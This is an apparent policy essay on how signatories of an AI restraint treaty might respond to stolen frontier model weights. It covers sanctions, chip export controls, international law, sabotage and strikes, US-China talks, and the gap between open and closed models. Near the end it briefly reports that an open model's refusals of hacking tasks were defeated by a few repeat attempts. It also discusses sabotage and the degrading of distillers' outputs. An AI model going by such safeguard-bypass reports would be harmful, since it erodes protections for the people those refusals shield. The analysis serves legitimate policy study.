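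The day before the memorandum came out, a House committee had approved a bill that would give the government 180 days to identify the attackers, whose names would be published. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters can't supply with controlled goods without a licence. The president could also freeze the attackers' assets, but wouldn't have to. Just Security defends that discretion, arguing that a president who can postpone a penalty has something to bargain with.

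Discretion also makes it easy to do nothing. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved the listings but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October there was still no such action over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Washington treated Pakistan much the same way in the 1980s.

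In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their own account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It says they took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Its three recommendations are all for American AI companies, which it says should detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they learn with one another.

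China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations in July, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and promised "necessary measures" if US actions harmed China's interests, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that by September it was warning of countermeasures again. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

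China's threats carry weight because the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which many advanced products need. Just Security considers Chinese export controls on such minerals the most serious form of retaliation. The risk of retaliation should be much smaller if China is a signatory and the thief is someone else, because few other countries could do comparable damage.

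### When Washington did impose sanctions

The United States did punish two other thefts in 2026, under a 2022 law on stolen trade secrets. It first used the law in February, against a Russian broker called Operation Zero. The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes how Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight tools for hacking unpatched software flaws from the American defence contractor that employed him. Operation Zero advertises that it resells such tools to customers including the Russian government.

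Like weights, these tools are files that a thief can copy without limit. Sanctions on the broker could not recover the stolen tools, but could make it harder for the broker to get paid for any it sells next.

On 19 October the government used the law again, against five Chinese organisations linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January of stealing AI trade secrets. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that the sanctions hit the start-up he founded and MiraclePlus, an investment programme that had given it seed money. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the penalties for MiraclePlus's funds, which include frozen property, a ban on foreign exchange and bank transfers under American jurisdiction, and a limit of $10 million a year on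 loans from American banks. Punishing investors may well deter others from financing a thief, which matters if the thief is a company that needs money for chips.

The sanctions came about two and a half years after prosecutors first charged Ding. By then, a judge had dismissed the economic espionage charges, which require proof that the accused meant to benefit a foreign government, and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. A thief with 1,000 chips could train a stolen model much further in two and a half years, so signatories that want to limit its use can't wait for a court.

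### What changes when the thief has the weights

A distiller needs repeated access to a model, so a government can offer to lift sanctions if the distiller stops. Just Security bases its whole strategy on this. It proposes starting with the Entity List, then sanctioning individuals and the services that supply fake accounts, and freezing the assets of entire laboratories only as a last step. At every stage, the companies could win relief by verifiably ending their distillation campaigns.

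A weight theft is over once the weights are copied, so the thief has no ongoing campaign to stop in exchange for sanctions relief. If the signatories demanded the model's return, they could never confirm that the thief had kept no copies, so they would have to keep the sanctions forever or lift them on trust. Either way, the thief would have little reason to cooperate. The signatories would do better to demand things they can check, such as letting inspectors count the thief's chips and see how the thief uses them. They could also make relief depend on no copies turning up elsewhere, although a third party might leak one.

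On the other hand, weight theft is a simpler accusation than distillation. Whether a model's answers count as trade secrets is a new legal question, which is one reason Just Security prefers other laws to the 2022 law for distillation cases. Weights that a company keeps locked up look much more like an ordinary trade secret. China could not call stealing them a standard industry technique, and as a signatory it would have its own weights to protect.

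### Why chips are the stronger lever

A country under financial sanctions can look for other banks and buyers, but it has few other places to get AI chips. MIRI describes how few companies supply them. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them in a couple of plants, and the machines that print the finest circuits come only from ASML in the Netherlands. Three companies, two Korean and one American, dominate the special memory the chips need. Khan could choose among dozens of European workshops, and North Korea appears to have learned to make centrifuge parts at home, but an outsider could not do the same with chips for many years.

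The United States and China, the likely leaders of an agreement, also own most of the chips already in use. The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, according to a 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. Together they could cut an outsider off from about 88% of that compute, and more if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands joined.

There is already some evidence that chip shortages can delay new models. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that DeepSeek released its V4 model late because it tried and failed to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, then went back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek still uses Huawei's chips to run the finished model. A thief may be in a similar position, since running a stolen model on second-rate hardware is much easier than training a better one. Chip controls are therefore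 better at preventing a thief from improving the stolen model than from using it.

MIRI also expects an outsider's chips to wear out. In 2024 Meta reported 220 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which is equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so the share that fails permanently should be lower. Even at 9%, a thief that started with 1,000 chips and could replace none would have about 750 after three years and 620 after five. Wear would matter in a halt that lasts decades, but it is far too slow to stop a thief that needs only a month of training.

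Chips also get past export controls, as large-scale smuggling into China shows. Some Chinese technology companies that Washington put on the Entity List have created new subsidiaries within weeks to keep buying, according to research that Just Security cites. A rule that would have covered such subsidiaries automatically was on hold until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that Washington should directly address the link between distillation and access to chips.

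MIRI's plan would deny chips to every country outside the agreement, whether or not it steals anything. That keeps a thief's stock of chips small from the start, but it also leaves the signatories no chip access to withdraw as punishment. To deter theft, they could let well-behaved outsiders use some of the signatories' monitored chips for harmless work and end that access after a theft. But MIRI wants to offer this access as a reward for joining, so giving it to outsiders would make membership less attractive. Limited access might be a reasonable compromise.

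### Renting chips abroad

A thief that can't buy chips might rent them. In the years before 2026, Chinese developers trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia, sometimes physically carrying the data there. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control office, issued a rule to curb this, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, suppliers of advanced chips need a licence under the rule if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't escape it by splitting a customer's computing among them. It also requires licences for shipping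 advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but it exempts qualifying American companies.

Moonshot expects the rule to slow its releases. It usually leaves six months between major releases, but would need 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast comes from unnamed sources and was made while Moonshot still had access to overseas computing. If it is roughly right, cutting off rented chips could halve a capable developer's pace.

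The rule would do much less against a weight thief. It applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, a customer just under the threshold could give a stolen model 10^24 FLOP of further training in 38 days. Running the model takes a few dozen chips at most. The rule also depends on what the supplier knows, so a thief could rent chips through a front company in a country the rule doesn't cover.

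A restraint agreement could do better than this. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors at monitored sites would check what the chips are used for, including by customers who connect from abroad. The signatories could then look for a stolen model on their own chips without knowing who the customer really was. The inspections would not cover cloud companies outside the agreement. Just Security suggests threatening to sanction these companies if they serve a blacklisted developer, so that they have to choose between that customer and the American market.

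The November rule also removed the one American export control on weights themselves. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had introduced the control in January 2025 for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. Four months later, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the framework. A thief would never have applied for a licence, but the control might have helped against a cloud company or broker that knowingly handled a stolen copy. The signatories would probably want to restore something like it.

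### What the law allows

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. An outsider that trains a stolen model past the signatories' limits therefore does not breach the agreement.

The state that stole the model may not have broken international law by doing so either. Almost every country punishes spying at home, but no treaty generally forbids states to spy on one another in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state does it may be. For example, the victim would have a stronger case if the hackers damaged a laboratory's computers while breaking in.

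In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain, and the G20 countries made a similar commitment two months later. A government responding to a theft could cite these promises, but they aren't legally binding, and the thief could say that it took the weights for national security rather than commercial gain.

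This matters because only some punishments require the thief to have broken international law. A state may take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats or refusing visas, whether or not the thief did so. But if it wants to break one of its own obligations to the thief, it must show that the thief broke international law first, and its response must be proportionate, under conditions the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. Seizing a foreign central bank's assets would probably have to meet those conditions.

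Refusing to sell chips is usually the legally safer response. World Trade Organization members promise not to restrict exports, but the rules make an exception for essential security interests. In 2019 a WTO panel upheld Russia's use of the exception against Ukraine, while ruling that panels could check whether a real emergency existed. American law also sets a low standard of proof for putting a company on the Entity List. Officials need only reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company threatens national security or foreign policy. The signatories could stop chip sales within days on evidence too weak for a court, and resume them if the accusation turned out to be wrong.

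Holding a government responsible for private hackers is harder. Under the commission's rules, a state is generally responsible for a private group's actions only if it directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own. The September advisory claims only that Beijing was probably aware of the distillation, which would not meet that standard.

The MIRI draft would let signatories respond, starting with sanctions, to any country that is credibly moving towards superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. But the draft might not cover a non-signatory that stole a model and used it only for cyberattacks.

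The UN Security Council could bind states outside the agreement, because every UN member must obey its decisions on sanctions. In April 2004, after Khan's confession, the Council passed Resolution 1540, which required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control exports of related materials. Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council that year, voted for it. If the United States and China both signed the agreement, two of the five countries with vetoes would already be parties to it, but Russia could still veto sanctions against a thief allied with it.

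## Can a stolen model be contained or disabled?

Signatories can't contain a stolen model by having it deleted, because they can only verify deletion on one machine at a time. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a "proof of secure erasure", in which an inspector fills a device's whole memory with random data and then reads it back. If a server with 100 terabytes of storage returns all 100 terabytes correctly, it has no room left for a one-terabyte model. But the inspector has to know how much storage the device has, and the test can't detect a copy on a separate drive.

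Containment has to limit what the thief can do with the model. The signatories can harden the likely targets, or find the sites that run the model and either cut them off or disable them by cyber or military means.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights only to approved researchers. On 3 March someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Torrents let downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another without a central server.

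On 6 March Meta asked the model-hosting site Hugging Face to remove copies of the LLaMA weights. Two weeks later it sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded them. Both sites complied, but the weights kept circulating by torrent. The four LLaMA models together took up about 235 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that could run the smallest one on a laptop. In July Meta openly released the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

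Takedown requests work on companies that obey the law and host the file publicly. They would not stop a state from using stolen weights kept on its own servers. They might help a little if the thief published a frontier model, because most people would need to rent chips to run a model that large, and the rental companies would have reason to cooperate.

### Hardening the targets

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016 with hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It published some and tried to auction the rest. One of the unpublished tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that the NSA had kept to itself for more than five years. According to Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg of *The Washington Post*, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft.

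Microsoft patched the Windows flaw that the EternalBlue exploit uses on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later, and on 12 May the WannaCry worm used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts, and the health service estimated that it had to cancel 19,000 appointments. Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, although the health service's IT agency had sent warnings in March and April. In June another worm, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue. It could reach patched machines with stolen passwords, which helped it do damage that the White House put at $10 billion.

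The NSA's warning gave Windows users 59 days to patch before WannaCry. Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. About 26% would still be vulnerable after 59 days, compared with 13% if the warning had come 30 days earlier. The rate is invented, and hospitals with old equipment patch more slowly, but the example shows why the signatories should start patching when they first suspect a theft, before they know who did it.

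A stolen AI model would be harder to defend against than the NSA's stolen hacking tools. The NSA knew which flaws its tools exploited, so it could tell Microsoft exactly what to fix. A model's owner doesn't have a list of every flaw the model could exploit. It can search for flaws with its own copies, but the thief needs only one that someone hasn't patched.

An owner can warn software companies without admitting to a theft. Microsoft's bulletin in March 2017 didn't credit anyone with reporting the flaw. A signatory that lost its weights might be tempted to keep quiet too, fixing its own systems without telling the other signatories. Their hospitals and power grids would remain exposed, and if they found out later, they would have good reason to suspect it of hiding something worse.

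Hardening can also guard against some attempts to build weapons. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This helps only if nearly all of them do it, since a thief can order from a company that doesn't.

### Finding and cutting off the sites

The signatories could also look for the data centre running the model, although small sites are hard to find from outside. Scher and colleagues would encourage signatories to help detect dangerous AI work in countries outside the agreement, but not require them to.

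If the thief uses chips in the signatories' own data centres, inspectors could stop further training more easily than use. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could prevent a monitored site from training large models while still letting it run them. But running a stolen model would look much like running a permitted one. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard monitoring inference would be, and expect it to get harder as models improve.

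Their draft also allows for chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely. They cite an estimate that such mechanisms would take two to five years to develop if they had to withstand tampering by a capable state. Chips that a thief already owned wouldn't have them.

If the stolen model is running in a country that wants to help, the government there can cut the power or seize the machines. If it is running on the thief's own territory, other governments can restrict only what crosses the border, such as chips, spare parts and internet traffic. Blocking internet traffic would hinder cyberattacks, but weapons research and further training don't need a connection. The thief could also send a copy abroad with its hackers. North Korea, for example, already has hackers working from other countries.

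### What Article XII would allow

If nothing else works, the signatories might try to disable the site themselves. Article XII of the MIRI draft sets out rules for this and permits what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions, which include sabotage by hacking, seizing clusters of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware and the facilities that support it.

Any signatory may act alone, without asking the Executive Council first, if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is engaged in, or about to begin, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of specified articles. The target does not have to be a signatory.

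Force is meant to be a last resort. Except in emergencies, a signatory should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But most thefts could easily count as emergencies, because a thief with 1,000 chips could complete 10^24 FLOP of further training in a month, before sanctions had much effect.

The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the signatory must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not use the action to take territory, change a government or extract resources. Scher and colleagues don't require countries to build data centres away from cities, because they think attackers could probably shut down the centres without much collateral damage.

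The signatory must also publish a statement explaining the purpose of the action, the activities and assets it targets, and the conditions for stopping. The signatory can delay publication until security permits, but a covert operation would still be hard to fit into this rule, because states often keep sabotage secret so that the victim can avoid retaliating.

The action must end when the coalition certifies the dangerous activities have stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or loses its chips, or when the state that acted decides the threat is over. None of these conditions requires proof that the weights are gone, so they can be used after a theft.

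Other signatories promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or respond to it with reprisals or sanctions. This could prevent a conflict between the United States and China after one of them attacks the other's friend. But the promise doesn't bind the thief or its allies outside the agreement.

Afterwards, the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, the Council can penalise the state as it would for any other breach. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. In a variant of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a 15-member Council decides most matters by majority. A finding against a great power would then be possible, though still hard to enforce.

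Scher and colleagues base the whole article on the right to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but Article 51 refers to cases where an armed attack occurs. Many governments and lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but few would extend that to a country training a model. The signatories can waive their own objections to such strikes, but not the rights of a country that hasn't signed.

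### Is having the weights enough?

Nothing in the draft's first eight articles bans an outsider from merely holding stolen weights. Article I, which the variant gives in full, bans developing or deploying superintelligence and anything that materially advances towards it. A government could argue that a theft counts as such an advance because it brings the thief closer to the frontier. The thief could reply that the theft did not improve the world's best model.

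Articles II and III define terms and set up the coalition. Article IV limits training. Articles V to VII cover where chips are, who makes them and how inspectors monitor them, and Article VIII restricts research. The agreement controls chips and training because inspectors can check them, so it doesn't cover the weights themselves.

A thief that trains the model further is easier to act against because, under a definition in Article II, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits in Article IV without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The table applies these rules to an outsider as if the limits covered it, as the drafters clearly intend.

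| What the thief does | Article involved | Would it justify a Protective Action? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the weights | None | No |
| Runs the model on 16 H100s or fewer | None | No |
| Runs it on a larger, undeclared cluster | V | Only with evidence that the aim is superintelligence |
| Trains it further with more than 10^23 FLOP | IV | Yes, because the draft assumes that aim |
| Uses it to find better ways to train general AI | VIII | Probably, if anyone can prove it |
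| Uses it for cyberattacks or biological weapons | None | No |

A model that was already superintelligent would be different, because running it would count as deploying it. For today's models, the signatories would need evidence of what the thief was doing with its chips, which is the hardest thing to learn from outside. They could instead treat the theft itself as proof that the thief meant to train the model further. That seems weak as a general rule, because a thief may want the model for spying or cyberattacks.

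The gap matters most for biological weapons. A state could use a stolen model to develop one without breaking any limit in the AI agreement, and the signatories would have to rely on the Biological Weapons Convention or the ordinary law of self-defence. They may prefer this, because if possessing a stolen model were enough to justify an attack, any signatory could bomb a country by claiming that it had a copy.

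### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep rival powers from racing to superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait to see if it succeeded. They might start with spying and covert hacking, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

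Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already roughly describes the position of the great powers. They want states to make it more stable by stating clearly how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and letting one another see more of their projects. They also want governments to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom they don't expect MAIM to deter.

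Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), questioned the analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence, because under MAIM a state would have to attack first, based on its judgement of a rival's progress, rather than threaten to retaliate if attacked. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), argued that states can see a missile launch far more clearly than progress in AI, and that sabotage may only delay a project.

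David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the MIRI draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a threat deters only if the other side knows which red lines will trigger it, and that waiting for signs of superintelligence would leave too little time. The draft's limits on chips and training apply much earlier and are easier to measure.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that a frontier project is hard to hide from a determined intelligence service because it needs large data centres and many employees. They also argued that rivals can clarify the red lines by talking to each other, and that the threat doesn't have to be perfectly reliable to make a government hesitate.

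This reply is fairly convincing for a project with hundreds of thousands of chips, but much less so for a thief with 1,000. The thief doesn't need many researchers either, because somebody else has already built the model. Sabotage during a training run can ruin months of a developer's work, but a thief whose run fails can start again from the stolen weights.

Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada are a 2026 version of the idea, but they give the signatories no leverage over anyone outside the agreement.

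Deterrence may still work better before the theft. A state with a few valuable data centres might decide that a stolen model isn't worth the risk of losing them. But the threat would have to be believable, and it would do little to deter a thief that expected to stay hidden.

### What sabotage and bombing achieved in Iran

Iran has experienced both kinds of attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant before researchers discovered it in 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there.

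Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged and kept enriching uranium. Ivanka Barzashka concluded in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Stuxnet did little to set back enrichment, and that Iran's ability to enrich grew during the period when the worm was supposed to be slowing it. Others think Stuxnet caused a longer delay, partly by making Iranian engineers doubt their equipment. The worm also escaped to about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but did little harm to those it wasn't targeting.

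The bombing in June 2025 did far more damage. Israel started it, and the United States joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, apart from one at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back one to two years.

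But the bombing also left outsiders knowing less about what remained. By 13 November 2026, Iran had still not let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors return to any site bombed in that campaign. The IAEA did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

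EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported that the agency can also no longer establish how much highly enriched uranium Iran has or where it is, and that its estimate of 440.9 kilograms dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. By the IAEA's standard, that amount would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

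The 2025 campaign did not settle the matter either. Another war broke out on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That war also sharply reduced shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

Attackers can destroy a thief's chips, which, like the centrifuges, take time to replace. The weights are more like the uranium, but much easier to move. Suppose a thief has 1,000 H100s spread equally over five sites, and the signatories destroy four. At the speed assumed earlier, a 10^24 FLOP training run would take about five months on the remaining 200 chips, instead of one month on all 1,000. Those 200 chips could still hold about a dozen copies of a trillion-weight model, which together could work on about 800 tasks at once.

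Tight chip controls would make the effects of a strike last longer. But the loss of inspectors in Iran is a reason to hesitate, because a thief that might have let inspectors count its chips is less likely to admit them after a bombing. The signatories would then have trouble proving that the threat was over, and might feel they had to strike again.

### Who the thief is

The right response depends heavily on who has the model. Governments have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of those countries had a nuclear weapon at the time. Even a limited attack on a nuclear-armed thief's data centre could start a war far worse than anything the thief was likely to do with the model.

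Suppose a strike would prevent 1 unit of harm but might start a war that would do 100 units. The strike is worth the risk only if the chance of war is below 1%. If the worst retaliation would do 5 units of harm, as it might with a small state, the signatories could accept a chance of up to 20%. These numbers are invented, and a government that expected the stolen model to lead to superintelligence would put the harm prevented much higher. Scher and colleagues compare an outsider building superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view even a dangerous strike could make sense, but only with good evidence that the thief was close to building superintelligence.

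Against most nuclear-armed thieves, the signatories would therefore have to rely on hardening and limiting the supply of chips. They might also try covert sabotage, which is less likely to start a war as long as both sides can pretend it didn't happen.

A small state without nuclear weapons is easier to contain. It probably has few large data centres, depends on foreign suppliers and has little power to resist the United States and China together. If either country protects it, a strike could split the agreement. Both would have to accept the evidence before a strike, even though Article XII would let either act alone. A small state could also use the stolen model to retaliate through cyberattacks, so the signatories would want to harden their systems before threatening it.

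Arresting criminals who have stolen a model is easier than bombing a state that has stolen one, provided that the criminals live somewhere with a cooperative government. But criminals can recover quickly. In February 2024, police from ten countries took down 34 servers belonging to the ransomware gang LockBit. The gang was back online within days, although the operation badly hurt its reputation and business. A gang with a stolen model could likewise move a copy to new chips, but it would need much more expensive hardware than an ordinary ransomware gang and would have to find it without attracting attention.

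If the criminals' host government refuses to act, the signatories also have to deal with that government. Russia, for example, rarely extradites hackers who attack foreigners. Military action would be a poor response to a gang with a few dozen chips in an apartment building.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed to talk about AI in May 2026, and one stated American aim was to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists. After Donald Trump visited China that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described talks "aimed at halting proliferation" of such models to non-state actors, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). China confirmed the dialogue but gave no details of its scope.

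Several Chinese experts supported something similar. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic, but recommended narrow cooperation on shared risks, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. She warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured crisis communication and early warning, but said China wouldn't accept rules that the United States had written alone. She didn't want security to become an excuse for restricting open-source models. The two governments could disagree about this if they tried to stop the weights of strong models from spreading.

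Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September the two countries discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first dialogue had taken place by 24 September.

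Two days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) called it an incremental step, with no major breakthrough. The governments also planned another round of talks by November, which the White House named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

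Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the dialogue there would cover shared testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

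After Shenzhen, Bessent emphasised the result on military AI, saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He described no joint plan for keeping strong models from non-state actors.

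The alert channel could still be useful after a theft. If the United States lost a model's weights, it could warn China early enough for both to start patching, and each could check whether the thief was using chips on its territory. But Bessent has described the alerts as covering serious incidents involving a country's own models, and it isn't clear that a theft would count before the model caused harm. American officials might also hesitate to tell their main rival that their best model had been stolen, especially while accusing Chinese companies of copying other models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

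## When is it better to accept the loss or tighten the limits?

The signatories can accept the loss or tighten their own limits instead of acting against the thief. If they accept the loss, they leave their rules unchanged and don't treat the theft as a reason to build more, though they can still patch software and cut off the thief's access to chips. They would tighten the limits because an outsider now has a better starting point.

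### When can the signatories live with a theft?

The signatories can most easily accept a theft if the thief has few chips. MIRI argues that a country without many chips could neither train frontier models in a reasonable time nor run existing ones at a competitive cost. Better algorithms might eventually make up for the shortage, but MIRI expects this to take many years.

A stolen model could shorten that wait, so the signatories would have to keep checking. Suppose a thief has 500 H100s, and the model needs another 10^26 FLOP of training to become dangerous. At the speed assumed earlier, the training would take 16 years. If the thief's methods improved threefold a year, as the whole industry's have, and the thief timed the start of training to finish as early as possible, it would take about three and a half years in total. If the methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, it would take about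 seven.

The thief also needs skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research. A halt would put many of them out of work, and MIRI worries that even a few who moved abroad could give an outsider's project a large boost. It proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research and arresting those who go abroad to do dangerous work. The safer research jobs would matter most after a theft, because a state with a stolen frontier model would be a much more attractive employer than one without.

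A theft is also easier to accept if the stolen model is much less capable than one that would be dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues thought that in August 2025 running existing models didn't obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. The September 2026 proposal on breakout time predicted that GPT-6 would speed up AI research drastically. If that is right, a theft would have been much easier to accept under a freeze on development that began in 2025 than under one that began in December 2026.

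### How far behind are open models?

The thief gains less from stolen weights if it could already have downloaded a model nearly as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap on 3 December by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index of ability. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

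Other measurements mostly give larger gaps, especially for hacking. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, had measured a larger gap for one leading Chinese model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared a newer open model with the closed frontier.

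| Source | Ability measured | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average of the best | 4 months |
| Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These gaps make theft look less valuable than in the earlier example, where theft cut the breakout time of an outsider two years behind the frontier (the time it needs to reach dangerous AI) from four years to two. An outsider that can download a model three months behind the frontier already has a breakout time of only two years and three months, so stealing the best model shortens it by 11%. With a gap of eight months, theft shortens it by 25%. The calculation assumes that the outsider has a frontier team's chips and skills.

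Losing the safeguards also matters less when similar open models barely have any. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

But a model's average gap can differ from its gap in the abilities that matter most. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights were released, yet UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. All these comparisons use models the testers could access, while a thief might take a stronger one that the company has kept private.

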